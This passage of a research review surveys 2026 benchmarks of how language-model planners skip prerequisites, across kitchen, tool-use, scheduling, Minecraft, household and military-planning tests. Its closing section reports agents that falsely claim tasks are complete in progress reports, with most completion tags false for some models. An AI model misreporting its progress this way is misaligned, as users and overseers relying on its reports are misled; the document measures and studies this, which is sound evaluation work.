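The executor also misses some prerequisites. Two of the three causes that Lu and colleagues give for latent failures involve something that should have happened earlier in the plan. The more common of the two is contamination that spreads by contact. The other is a commonsense precondition that the recipe leaves out, such as washing a dirty egg before cracking it. An ordinary reader would call the unwashed egg a skipped prerequisite, but the executor still allows it to be cracked. The third cause, leaving the oven on or the fridge open once the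 food is ready, arises after the goal is reached.

Many of these errors are irreversible, meaning that no later action can undo them. Of the 29 Claude Opus 4.6 plans with a latent failure, 28 had an irreversible one, compared with 24 of 56 for GPT-5.4. Lu and colleagues say that most latent failures are irreversible. This is true for the six models combined (about 79%), but the figure is just under half for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

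### Tool-using plans marked by a judge

Most LLM agents work with software tools, on tasks that rarely have a hand-written world model. The *Agent Planning Benchmark* (June 2026) tests 12 multimodal models on 4,209 cases from 22 domains, some with images or video. In 1,109 cases, the model writes a whole plan and its sequence of tool calls before any action is taken. In another 900, the model is given the record of a partly finished task, including what each tool returned, and predicts the next one to three actions. The remaining 2,200 cases add irrelevant tools, break a tool or make the task impossible.

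The judge decides whether a plan is correct and marks any of the six error types it finds. Logic errors, the class that includes missing prerequisites, appeared in 6.3% of whole plans by GPT-5 and 45.1% of those by InternVL3.5-30B-A3B, an open model. The other ten models fell in between. For predictions of the next actions, the rate ranged from 12.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) to 44.3% (InternVL3.5-30B-A3B).

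These figures are not a reliable upper bound on missing prerequisites, even though the class is broader, because some missing prerequisites may have been counted in other classes. A whole plan that omits a required sub-task counts as incomplete, and a later step may well depend on that sub-task. Between 2.9% and 47.9% of whole plans were incomplete. For next-action predictions, the corresponding error is stopping before the task is finished, which occurred at a rate of 0.8–4.4% and is closer to a false success than to a skipped prerequisite.

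The hallucination class covers made-up facts and intermediate results. It may also contain hallucinated progress, since a plan that relies on the output of a search that was never run would belong here. Hallucinations affected 2.7–32.8% of whole plans but at most 2.6% of next-action predictions. A plausible explanation is that a model that can see tool results is less likely to make them up. But the two settings also use different cases and ask for different amounts of planning, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

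Comparing logic error rates for whole plans and next-action predictions can be misleading. GPT-5 had a logic error in 6.3% of its whole plans but in 16.3% of its next-action predictions. A whole plan has more places to go wrong than a prediction of one to three actions, so under a single standard we would expect whole plans to have the higher rate. The standards probably differ, since the evaluation of whole plans emphasizes whether the plan can solve the task. On a matched set of 300 cases, the benchmark's own analysis found that writing the whole plan was harder than predicting the next actions. All the models also became less accurate as the number of actions to predict rose from one to three.

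The judge's mistakes matter most for the best models. If, hypothetically, the judge caught 80% of plans with a logic error and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, GPT-5's measured rate of 6.3% would correspond to a true rate of about 1.7%, and the highest measured rate, 45.1%, to about 53%.

To limit false alarms, the benchmark instructs its judge not to treat a departure from the reference plan as a logic error if the alternative is feasible. The benchmark paper acknowledges that automatic judging can introduce bias and occasional misjudgments, and that the main judge is a proprietary model its provider may update. A later run could therefore give different rates for the same plans.

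Another possible source of bias is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 expanded many of the tasks and extracted the reference plans, but was also one of the 12 models tested. It came third on whole plans, with 64.1% correct against 74.5% for GPT-5, which is evidence against a large advantage but doesn't rule out a small one.

In 300 cases, a tool returns an error partway through the task and the benchmark supplies a substitute. The best response is to switch to the substitute, which the models did in 37.7–78.0% of cases. GPT-4o switched in 42.3% and used some other tool for a different action in 46.3%. In some of the latter cases it may have found a sensible workaround, and in others it may have continued as if the failed call had worked. The second behavior is hallucinated progress, but the published categories don't separate the two.

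### Tasks with a prerequisite that nobody can supply

The clearest evidence in the *Agent Planning Benchmark* comes from its impossible tasks, which it compares to being asked to make tea without a cup. If a necessary condition is missing and the available tools can't supply it, no valid plan exists. A model that writes a plan anyway has to assume the missing condition or break one of the task's rules.

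The designers turned 100 solvable tasks into 400 impossible ones by adding contradictory constraints, referring to information the model could not have (for example, a restaurant discussed in that morning's meeting), removing the tools the task required, or removing the image the task was about. The correct response to each is to reject the task.

All 12 models recognized contradictions fairly well, refusing 60–80% of the tasks that contained them. Refusal rates varied much more on the other kinds of task, from 6% to 65% when information was missing, 2% to 75% when tools were missing, and 11% to 89% when the image was missing. A model can find a contradiction in the text, but to notice that something is missing, it has to work out what the plan needs and then check whether those things are available, which is the same work as checking preconditions.

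Models that wrote good plans for solvable tasks did not always notice when a task was impossible. Gemini 3 Pro ranked second on whole plans but refused only 16% of the tasks with a missing image. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ranked third, refused only 16% of the tasks with missing tools. GPT-5 was best at noticing missing images, at 89%, but refused only 40% of the tasks with missing information, fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

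A high refusal rate alone proves little, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. GPT-5 scored 74.5% on solvable tasks, so it does not refuse everything. The refusal rate could also miss some good responses. A good assistant might answer the restaurant request by asking which restaurant the user meant, and whether that counts as a refusal depends on the judge. These rates don't carry over to ordinary work, because all 400 tasks were built to be impossible. They measure how often a model overlooks a gap when there is one, not how often gaps occur.

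### State tracking in scheduling and allocation

Some planning tasks, such as rostering nurses or dividing materials among building sites, have few physical actions but many interlocking constraints. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates such tasks from a catalogue of more than 30 types. Each prompt contains all the information needed, and a language model, GPT-oss-120b, checks the answer against a list of conditions for that task.

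The best of 18 model configurations, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, met every condition on 63.17% of the 467 test tasks. On average, it satisfied 92.35% of a task's conditions. The first figure is lower because a single missed condition makes the whole answer incorrect, just as a single faulty step does for a plan. On tasks with 15 or more conditions, the share of fully correct answers fell to 40.0%.

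Zhao and colleagues also sorted the failed answers from 11 of the configurations by their main error. State tracking, which they define as failing to preserve or update an evolving solution, accounted for 5.3–11.3% of failures. These shares aren't directly comparable because the models failed at different rates. GPT-5.4 at highest effort had the largest share, 11.3%, but it failed only about 37% of the tasks, so state tracking was the main error in at most 4.2% of all its answers. Qwen3-32b had a share of 6.3% but failed nearly every task, so its figure for all answers is up to 6.3%, higher than GPT-5.4's.

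State tracking was the main error in at most 3.5–6.3% of all answers across the 11 configurations. The true figures may be somewhat lower, because Zhao and colleagues left out blank answers and refusals when they sorted the failures.

The state-tracking category is also narrow. Each failed answer has only one main error, and between 60.9% and 83.5% of failures fell under wrong calculation or assignment, which includes timing and scheduling mistakes. A schedule that starts the painting before the plaster is dry could easily be counted there, although a checker with the right preconditions would report a skipped prerequisite. The state-tracking share is therefore a poor estimate of how often these plans assume unfinished work, and it is probably too low.

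### Older benchmarks and newer models

Some earlier benchmarks classify errors more finely than later ones. *Embodied Agent Interface*, a 2024 household benchmark by Li and colleagues, separates missing steps from steps in the wrong order, so it can show whether a planner never opens the fridge or opens it too late. In the *Agent Planning Benchmark*, both can count as logic errors.

In their 2022–2023 work, Valmeekam and colleagues, who built *PlanBench*, also evaluated plans a second time with the preconditions relaxed. If a plan reaches the goal only when the checker ignores preconditions, the model has chosen actions with the right effects but failed to make them possible. If the plan still misses the goal, adding the missing preparations won't be enough to fix it. The 2026 rates above don't separate these two kinds of failure, which need different repairs.

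The clearest evidence of progress since then comes from comparing older and newer models on the same cases. In the *Agent Planning Benchmark*, GPT-4o (2024) made a logic error in 36.4% of whole plans and GPT-5 (2025) in 6.3%, while the share of correct plans rose from 19.5% to 74.5%. The logic error rate fell less between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, from 15.2% to 6.9%. The improvement was also smaller on next-action predictions, where GPT-4o made a logic error in 31.3% and GPT-5 in 16.3%.

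As logic errors became rarer, other errors made up a larger share of those that remained. GPT-5 violated an explicit constraint in 16.4% of its whole plans, more than twice as often as it made a logic error. A developer who measures only a recent model's overall success could easily mistake one kind of error for the other.

These models differ in more than how long they reason before answering, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues ran a better test, using the same model at several levels of effort. GPT-5.4 solved 58.09% of the tasks at medium effort, 58.56% at high and 63.17% at the highest. The first increase is about two tasks out of 467. Seed-2.0-pro improved much more, from 30.63% at medium effort to 44.33% at high. More reasoning helps with this kind of planning, but by very different amounts depending on the model. It is unclear whether it reduces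 skipped prerequisites in particular, because the breakdown of errors covers these two models only at their highest effort levels.

### Which comparisons hold

These rates can't be meaningfully averaged. Some are shares of failed answers and others are shares of all plans, so converting between them requires each model's failure rate. Even two shares of all plans can count different errors, such as failed preconditions in kitchen tasks and logic errors identified by a judge.

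Benchmark builders also choose how difficult the tasks are. When a smaller model completely solved one of the *PlanningBench* tasks, the generating program shifted toward harder constraints. In the *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lengthened many of the original tasks by an average of 4.5 steps. Lu and colleagues chose recipes that together use all 77 actions and 262 objects in their kitchen. These are reasonable ways to build a demanding test, but none of them produces a sample of what users ask for.

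Differences in plan length explain only part of the variation. Just 1% of Llama 3.3 70B's kitchen plans were free of immediate failures, while 91% of Llama-3.1-405B's plans in Kang's workflow tests were executable. If Kang's plans had 8 steps, the most that any of his tasks needed, the same error rate per step would leave about 75% of 25-step plans executable. If they had 4 steps, it would leave about 55%. The rest of the gap must come from the smaller model, the stricter kitchen and the different prompts, but the two studies don't show how much each contributed.

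Comparisons between models within one study are much safer, as long as the gap is large and the settings are known. GPT-5 makes fewer logic errors than GPT-4o on the same cases under the same judge. The proprietary models break fewer preconditions than the open-weight ones on the kitchen tasks, at the effort levels tested. These results still depend on the test conditions. When the *Agent Planning Benchmark* added irrelevant tools to a set of tasks, GPT-5's share of correct whole plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 26.7% to 21.4%. GPT-5 still scored higher, but its lead shrank by about a third.

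The published rates are mainly useful for knowing which errors to look for in a new planner. To estimate how often that planner skips prerequisites, developers have to test it on its own tasks and set of actions. The newest models in these studies date from early 2026, and later ones may do better or fail differently.

| Study | Models | Rate | What it counts | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
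| Lu and colleagues, tests of March 2026 | 6 | 66–99% | Plans with a failed precondition, or an unknown action or object | 100 plans per model |
| Lu and colleagues | 6 | 1.75–5.44 | Such failures per plan | 100 plans per model |
| Lu and colleagues | 6 | 29–56% | Plans with a latent failure | 100 plans per model |
| Lu and colleagues | 6 | 0–17% | Plans with no failure of either kind | 100 plans per model |
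| *Agent Planning Benchmark*, June 2026 | 12 | 6.3–45.1% | Whole plans with a logic error, according to a judge | 1,109 cases |
| *Agent Planning Benchmark* | 12 | 12.7–44.3% | Predictions of the next one to three actions with a logic error | 900 cases |
| *Agent Planning Benchmark* | 12 | 2.9–47.9% | Whole plans that leave out a required sub-task | 1,109 cases |
| *Agent Planning Benchmark* | 12 | 2–75% | Correct refusals when the required tools are missing | Impossible tasks of this kind |
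| Zhao and colleagues, May 2026 | 11 | 5.3–11.3% | Failures whose main error is state tracking | Each model's failed answers, without blanks and refusals |
| Kang, 2025 | 1 (Llama-3.1-405B) | 91% | Executable plans, with the shorter prompt | Solvable workflow problems |

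## Open-ended goals, where the planner must supply the prerequisites itself

The prompt in the kitchen benchmark listed the preconditions of every action, and the models still violated many of them. Ordinary requests, such as for an iron pickaxe or clean laundry, don't include such a list, so the planner must use what it learned in training to work out what has to happen first. The chain of steps may be long, and it may depend on something that doesn't exist. The user also may not have said what counts as finished.

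An open-ended goal often has no single set of prerequisites. *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of making a bed in Minecraft. A player can get wool from a sheep, take a finished bed from a village, or make wool from the string that spiders drop. If there is no sheep or village nearby, using string is the quickest route. A checker therefore has to identify the route a plan takes and test whether that route is complete, so it can't mark a plan down just for leaving out the sheep.

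### Minecraft plans that fail and get repaired

The planner in that paper, DEPS, ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, so its success rates are now mainly of historical interest. But its design shows how missing prerequisites are discovered when nobody has listed them. The language model writes its plan as lines of code, and each line names the materials and tool needed for that step. In a sample plan from the prompt, the last step is `craft(obj = {"wooden_axe":1}, {"planks": 3, "stick": 2}, tool = "crafting_table")`. A separate controller, trained to imitate recorded play, then tries to carry out each step in the game.

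When a step fails, a program turns the game's data on the inventory and surroundings into a short text. The language model uses this text to explain the failure and write a new plan. The prompt includes three worked examples of such explanations. In the first, the agent fails to mine iron ore because it has no tool and must craft a stone pickaxe first. In the second, it fails to craft a stone pickaxe because it has no cobblestone or sticks. In the third, it fails to make sticks because it has no planks.

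The researchers wrote these examples themselves, but the examples show why one repair is often not enough. Each added step has its own prerequisites, which the planner can also skip. The faulty iron-pickaxe plan, for instance, would fail first for lack of a furnace and then, once repaired, for lack of sticks. The text lists what the agent has, but the model must recall that iron ore requires a stone pickaxe. A model that hasn't learned this rule may be unable to explain the failure.

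Wang, Cai and colleagues ran each of 71 tasks at least 30 times, starting with an empty inventory, and varied how often DEPS could replan. The table's last column comes from a text version of the game that keeps only the recipes and mining rules and needs no controller.

| Task group | Example | No replanning | 1 round | 5 rounds | No set limit | Rules only, with replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
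| Basic | Wooden door | 28.6% | 50.6% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 100% |
| Simple tools | Stone pickaxe | 37.1% | 71.2% | 79.2% | 79.5% | 90% |
| Complex tools | Iron pickaxe | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 13.8% | 57.1% |
| Diamond | Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 50% |

Results for simple tools improved most in the first round, while results for complex tools barely improved until after the fifth. This fits the idea that longer chains have more missing prerequisites, which the planner discovers one at a time. Even with no set limit, runs ended after seven or eight rounds because the growing record of failures filled Codex's context window.

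However, DEPS repaired fewer prerequisites than the gains suggest. Replanning also gave the controller another try when it failed at a step whose prerequisites were all met. In separate tests, the controller mined three iron ore, the amount an iron pickaxe needs, in only 16% of attempts. In the text version, which doesn't use the controller, the failure rate for complex tools falls from 86% to 43%, although that version also uses a later edition of the game with somewhat different rules. The remaining failures are much better evidence of faulty planning.

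A stronger model wrote better first plans. Without replanning, GPT-4 completed 49.2% of the basic tasks and Codex completed 28.6%. Replanning narrowed the gap, raising GPT-4 to 89.3% and Codex to 79.8%. So a developer who measures only final success may miss that one model skips many more prerequisites than another, even though each repair takes time.

Minecraft also lets a planner discover a missing prerequisite by failing and then recover. Wang, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that dead ends may be uncommon in the environments they tested. A player who lacks a stone pickaxe can still make one. In cooking, a missed prerequisite can be irreversible, as when a cook cracks an egg into the batter without washing it first.

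### Goals that the game cannot satisfy

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, let GPT-4 choose its own goals in Minecraft, with only a standing instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible. GPT-4 proposed a task suited to the agent's current inventory and surroundings, wrote a program to carry it out, and revised the program for up to four rounds before moving on to another task. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's choices with random ones, the agent discovered 93% fewer items, which they attribute to some tasks being too hard when attempted out of order. Choosing the next goal therefore depended partly on recognizing which prerequisites the agent had already met.

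Some plans would have failed in any order because they called for items that did not exist in the game Voyager played. GPT-4 occasionally proposed crafting a "copper sword" or a "copper chestplate". It also wrote a program to craft an acacia axe, by analogy with acacia planks, which do exist. The game has only a wooden axe, which a player can make from acacia planks. The program stopped with the error "No item named acacia_axe" before reaching its next line, which would have announced "Acacia axe crafted." GPT-4 then corrected the name.

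The same paper gives an example of an ordinary skipped prerequisite. A program for making a stone shovel tried to craft sticks without enough wood and failed with the message "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks". GPT-4 then rewrote the program to count the planks first and fetch a log if there were fewer than two. Unlike the inventory text in DEPS, this message states what is missing, so the model has less to work out. The repair is also more general than inserting a step, because the new program still works when the agent starts with enough planks.

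Other errors can be harder to see in a written plan. GPT-4 tended to use cobblestone as furnace fuel, which the game doesn't accept. A reviewer who checks only whether the plan includes fuel would pass the plan, even though the smelting step still lacks a prerequisite.

It can also be unclear whether a task has succeeded. A second copy of GPT-4 classified each task as complete or incomplete from the agent's state. This is easy for "craft a stone shovel", because the shovel appears in the inventory. But a defeated spider leaves only a piece of string, and the checker sometimes failed to count the string as evidence of success. This error understates progress rather than overstating it. Wang, Xie and colleagues don't report how often the checker erred in either direction, or how often GPT-4 proposed impossible tasks. The check was still useful, since the agent discovered 73% fewer items without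 it.

Voyager's impossible tasks arose by accident, so nobody could score how well GPT-4 recognized them. *Plancraft* (December 2024), a later Minecraft benchmark, deliberately includes impossible tasks.

### Planning as if an absent object were present

In a home, the missing prerequisite is usually an ordinary object, and *HEAL* tests what models do when it is absent. It uses tasks from Li and colleagues' household benchmark, which give the model an instruction and a list of the objects in the scene. *HEAL* alters the instruction or the list in four ways, producing 2,574 prompts across two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The models return a set of goals, such as "the book is inside the carton", and a separate program would plan the actions.

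The researchers scored each answer by checking whether the model's output mentioned each absent object. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of absent objects mentioned among 12 models, one of which ran both with and without extended reasoning.

| Change | Example | VirtualHome | BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention an absent object that the task doesn't need | A warning not to bump into a printer, when there is none | 0–81.0% | 0–25.3% |
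| Remove a needed object from the scene | Put the books in the carton, with no books | 8.3–54.6% | 3.3–28.8% |
| Rename objects in the scene | "Bucket" becomes "pail" | 7.2–36.6% | 0–21.4% |
| Replace the scene with an unrelated one | Put the book on the shelf, with no book or shelf | 20.1–70.7% | 0–25.7% |

These are shares of questions rather than plans, and only the second and fourth changes remove something the task needs. Renaming tests whether the model keeps to the scene's vocabulary. The unneeded object can lead to a harmless error. In the printer example, the model added the goal of not touching the printer, which was already met because the room had no printer. When a needed object is missing, a plan skips a prerequisite only if the agent could have obtained the object.

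The larger models were much better at ignoring unneeded objects than at noticing that needed ones were missing. In VirtualHome, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned the unneeded objects in 0.2% of cases and the removed ones in 45.5%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 3.5% and 31.1%. A plausible explanation is that a model can leave out the printer and still plan the task, but leaving out the books means giving up the task. Model size also made little difference when the whole scene was wrong. GPT-4o mentioned absent objects in 60.9% of cases, compared with 66.5% for the much smaller Llama-3-8B.

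More reasoning did not reliably help. With its thinking mode on, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled renamed and unneeded objects better, but its rate for removed objects rose from 39.0% to 50.9%, and for unrelated scenes from 47.1% to 61.9%. Some smaller reasoning models noticed that a prerequisite was missing, then justified planning as if it were there. One, asked to wash clothes in a scene without a washing machine, wrote that the machine was "implied because the task involves loading clothes into it".

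A model can also avoid mentioning the absent object and still plan badly. Claude or Gemini turned on the shower when there was no washing machine and picked up a pair of trousers when there was no cat. Among the VirtualHome answers in which five of the larger models named no absent objects, the share that refused the task or gave an empty plan was 17–74% for unrelated scenes but only 3–20% when a needed object had been removed. The second range may understate how well the models did, because the refusal score treats an empty plan as the right answer whenever a needed object is missing, yet in one example *HEAL* approves of a model that leaves the missing soap out of its goals.

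Feedback worked better when it named the missing objects, which matches the difference between Voyager's error messages and DEPS's inventory text. With unrelated scenes, Llama-3-8B mentioned absent objects in 66.5% of cases before any feedback, 59.1% after a general message that the answer was inconsistent with the scene, and 25.4% after a message naming the objects. The more specific message requires a checker that already knows what is in the room, and even then the rate was more than a third of what it was before feedback.

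All these prompts were designed to provoke errors. With the original VirtualHome prompts, for 11 of the 12 models, at most 5.6% of the objects mentioned were absent, so the rates in the table should not be taken as estimates for everyday use. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. There is little evidence from real homes. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark* (Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei, 2026) pairs photographs of real homes and offices with instructions, but only 13 of its 258 examples are infeasible, too few to give a useful rate.

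### Requirements that nobody states

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) compares stated requirements with unstated ones, which the studies so far don't do. It covers military planning and tests models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The task is mission analysis, the stage in which a staff reviews the orders, intelligence and resources and sets out the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. Each of ten invented crises comes with 10 to 12 documents, some incomplete or contradictory. The model has to write a brief of at most 3,000 words covering, among other things, the tasks, assumptions, risks and resources.

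Experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail items about what these briefs say, and a language model, GPT-5.6, grades each brief against them. One item is whether the brief names the governments that have offered help. The documents list seven such governments in a single table, but a brief by Claude Opus 5 referred only to "willing regional partners", so it failed that item.

Most items are therefore not preconditions for an action, though a few come close. One requires the brief to include two questions before a recommendation goes to the national leadership: whether an aircraft carrier group is available, and whether the plans for two possible follow-on operations are ready. The same model's brief included the question about the ships but not the one about the plans. That omission could lead a commander to a decision they regret, but it doesn't make anything in the brief impossible to carry out, as the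 lack of a furnace does for smelting.

The items fall into three groups by where the answer comes from. The figures below pool 16 models and leave out items that describe mistakes to avoid. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Source of the requirement | Items failed | Share of failures that are outright omissions | Outright omissions as a share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
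| Stated in one document | 41.9% | 66.7% | 27.9% |
| Combined from several facts | 51.0% | 54.0% | 27.5% |
| Inferred | 66.6% | 59.5% | 39.6% |

In all 16 models, failures rise from stated to combined requirements and again from combined to inferred ones. Outright omissions, however, are about as common for combined requirements as for stated ones, and clearly more common only for inferred ones. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the failures by searching for keywords in the judge's explanations, which left 28% of them unclassified. Even if every unclassified failure on a stated item were an omission, the omission rate for stated items would be 37.8%, still below the 39.6% for inferred ones. Depending on how many of the unclassified failures were omissions, either stated or combined items could have the higher omission rate.

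The briefs scored lowest on items that required looking ahead. They passed 72% of the items on constraints, which the documents mostly spell out, but only 31% of those on what the commander would need to know before a decision. Identifying what the commander needs to know resembles finding prerequisites, since both require working back from a future action to what must be settled first.

Some of the benchmark's items describe a specific mistake, such as treating an uncertain intelligence assessment as confirmed, which resembles hallucinated progress more closely than an omission does. Models made such mistakes in about 27% of the cases where they could have. Unlike omissions, these mistakes were most common for stated facts (34.7%), followed by combined facts (28.2%) and inferred ones (21.0%). The figure for stated facts rests on only seven items, and both the judge and the human experts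 were less consistent on items that describe mistakes. Still, a planner that leaves out fewer stated facts may not be more careful about how certain those facts are.

### Are unstated prerequisites skipped more often?

*MA-Bench* supports the claim most directly, and other results agree with it. In the *Agent Planning Benchmark*, rejecting a task was generally easier for models when its text contained a contradiction than when a tool was missing. In *HEAL*, error rates were lower in BEHAVIOR, where the instructions state the goals almost explicitly, than in VirtualHome, where the model must infer, for example, that writing an email requires turning on the computer. But the two environments differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

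Because open-ended plans may be harder to grade, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested whether the judge made more mistakes on inferred items, where the models did worst. They compared its verdicts with the majority verdicts of four trained military planners. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.53 for stated items, 0.56 for combined ones and 0.51 for inferred ones. The sample was small, at 164 verdicts in total, but it shows no sign that the judge was less reliable on inferred items.

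Agreement on whether a brief satisfies an item doesn't prove that a good brief has to satisfy it. For example, one inferred item requires an explanation of how protecting civilians would weaken the opposing government. A competent staff might leave this out as obvious, particularly with a limit of 3,000 words. No human planners wrote briefs for comparison, so we don't know whether they would show the same gap between stated and inferred items. The word limit also lowers scores, since 18 of 20 models did better without it. But briefs that never reached the limit were weak on the same forward-looking parts, so truncation is not the whole explanation.

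The groups also contain different requirements, and the inferred ones may be harder than the stated ones. If so, stating them would not close the gap. The kitchen results also suggest that stating requirements is not enough, since the models there were given the preconditions.

The claim is therefore well supported for the content of written briefs and plausible, but untested, for the preconditions of actions. A direct test would give a planner the same tasks with and without the preconditions in the prompt, then run both sets of plans through the same executor. The difference in errors would show how many come from not knowing or recalling the preconditions, and the errors that remain when the prompt includes them would show how many the planner makes anyway. Developers need to know how many errors are of each kind, because adding preconditions to the prompt can fix only those that come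 from not knowing or recalling them.

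## How to check an agent's reports of its own progress

Unlike a written plan, a progress report can only be checked against a record of the environment from when the agent made the report. The check matters because many agents decide for themselves when to stop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang et al., September 2026), which tested such reports, also surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that 13 rely on a signal from the model to decide whether a run continues.

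### The procedure

1. Divide the task into stages that the environment's state can tell apart, and decide at which moments (checkpoints) the agent owes a report.
2. At each checkpoint, derive the true stage from the environment before reading the agent's reply.
3. Extract the reported stage from the reply with a fixed program.
4. Give the checkpoint one score: correct, acted instead of reporting, omitted, malformed or wrong stage.
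5. Sort the wrong stages into those the task has already passed and those it has not yet reached, and count premature claims of completion separately.

Determining the task's true stage before reading the agent's reply prevents fluent wording from influencing the evaluator. Wang and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a request to move a meeting to Friday and then notify the participants. The agent has moved the meeting but hasn't notified them, so it should report that something has changed and that the task isn't finished.

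| What the agent does next | Score |
|---|---|
| Says it will notify the participants and tags the task as unfinished | Correct |
| Sends the notifications without reporting | Acted instead of reporting |
| Says it will notify the participants but gives no tag | Omitted |
| Gives the right tag in a broken format | Malformed |
| Tags the task as ready to start | Wrong stage, already passed |
| Tags the task as completed | Wrong stage, premature completion |

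Wang and colleagues' scoring combines the last two rows, but only premature completion is hallucinated progress.

The rule for the true stage needs testing too. An early version of Wang and colleagues' rule counted 20 customer-service tasks as complete from the first message. These tasks should have ended with the agent transferring the customer to a human, but the rule did not check for the transfer. Until an audit caught the mistake, an agent would have lost marks for correctly reporting that work on these tasks was unfinished.

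The rate of premature completion also depends on the denominator. Suppose an agent passes 100 checkpoints with its tasks unfinished, reports at 20 of them, and claims completion in 10 of those reports. The rate is 10% of checkpoints but 50% of reports. If the agent also makes 30 correct claims of completion, then 25% of its completion claims are false. An agent can lower the per-checkpoint rate by staying silent. A user deciding how far to trust a claim of completion needs the 25% figure.

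### Reports during customer-service tasks

τ²-bench is a benchmark in which an agent with software tools helps a simulated customer. Wang and colleagues left its telecom tasks unchanged and added one instruction: every message to the customer must end with a tag for the current stage. The four tags stand for gathering information, being ready to act with nothing changed yet, having changed something with work left to do, and having finished. To find the true stage, they replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment. The environment's state can't separate the first two stages, so they accepted either tag before the first action.

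Eleven models ran the full set of tasks. Four of them gave the tag at only 0.6–10.1% of checkpoints. The other seven gave it at 93.2–100%, and the table shows how often they named the right stage.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.5% | about 16% | 84.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 96.4% | about 54% | 92.9% |
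| GPT-5.6 Sol, wrapper removed | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, wrapper removed | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, which the scoring program rejected, so Astra scored 0% at every stage until the researchers removed the wrapper. The 0% is fair if the program using the replies needs the tag with nothing around it, but it doesn't measure whether Astra named the right stage.

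In the five models that were weakest mid-task, most of the well-formed wrong tags understated progress. Of these wrong tags, 82–90% named a stage the task had already passed, and 10–18% claimed completion. Some of the understatement may come from the tag's name, since an agent about to take its third action could reasonably call itself "ready", although the instruction defined the word more narrowly.

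Premature completion was still a serious problem for a user who relied on the tags. GPT-4.1 was wrong at about 94% of mid-task checkpoints, so even a tenth of its errors is a large number. The published ranges imply that it claimed completion prematurely roughly 65–125 times, compared with 32 correct claims, so about two thirds or more of its completion tags were false. For GPT-5.5, the share was between about a third and a half.

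The wrong tags also clustered in particular runs. Among runs with at least two mid-task checkpoints, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were wrong at every checkpoint in 67% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 44%. Many of these runs involved customers with several faults to fix. Because of this clustering, a thousand checkpoints from a hundred runs are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent reports, and margins of error should reflect the number of runs.

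Astra had the opposite weakness, often tagging finished tasks as unfinished. It never gave the completion tag at the 18 checkpoints that followed a transfer to a human, or at the 42 others where the problem was fixed but the customer had not yet confirmed it. All 65 of its correct completion tags came from the remaining 75 checkpoints. Waiting for the customer is arguably sensible, because the agent may have no other way to learn that the phone works. Whether a report is true depends on the environment's state, but a fair test should also record what the agent could observe.

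Among the four OpenAI models, later releases were more accurate mid-task but less accurate after completion. Wang and colleagues caution that model generation may not be the only cause, since the models also ran with different reasoning settings. The results also depend on the task. Claude Opus 5 was right at 63.6% of the completion checkpoints it reached in telecom, but at 98.8% in the scripted test described next.

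### Scripted checkpoints and the effect of supplying the true stage

In a natural conversation, the stage, length and available actions all change together. Wang and colleagues built a second test, StageIF, so that they could choose the points at which a report is due. It has 12 scripted scenarios in scheduling and customer support, each with five checkpoints. Four checkpoints, one per stage, require a report, and the fifth requires a tool call without a report. The scripts also include the assistant's earlier messages, so a mistake at one checkpoint can't affect the next.

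Seven models answered each checkpoint 20 times per condition. Six of them reported their progress correctly in 0–18.8% of cases just before the first action and in 0–15.6% after the first step. GPT-5.5 was correct in 58.2% and 34.5% of cases, respectively. Once the task was finished, accuracy across all seven models ranged from 54.4% to 97.9%.

These low scores have a different cause from the ones in telecom. In StageIF, the models mostly omitted the report or called the next tool instead, and seldom named a wrong stage. The two problems need different fixes, and a single accuracy figure would not have distinguished them.

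Wang and colleagues then put the true stage into the prompt. If the models had failed mainly because they couldn't work out the stage, this should have closed most of the gap between their earlier reports and their final ones. It closed at most about a sixth of the gap in the six models that had a clear one. A reminder placed just before the reply raised accuracy by no more than 9.3 percentage points, compared with gaps of 29–89 points. The models did follow a simpler instruction, to add a marker only to their final reply, 99.0% of the time.

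In StageIF, agents mainly had trouble giving the report at all when they had something else to do. This result may not carry over to the telecom tasks, where most errors were reports of the wrong stage, and supplying the correct one could help much more.

One change to the scripts did produce hallucinated progress. When the researchers removed the tool for the remaining step and stated that another system was responsible for it, false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, even though the task was just as unfinished as before. Some of these reports may have referred only to the agent's own part. Developers whose agents hand work to one another could use separate tags for a finished part and a finished task, and check whether the false claims persist.

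When an agent's reports control the run, a missing report can matter as much as a false one. In a further test with eight models, Wang and colleagues compared an agent loop that reads the stage marker with one that stops when the model makes no tool call. The marker loop's completion rate was 13.0 percentage points lower. Missing markers ended 22.7% of its runs, and premature claims of completion ended 1.6%. The two loops also used different instructions, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference.

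### The final report of a household agent

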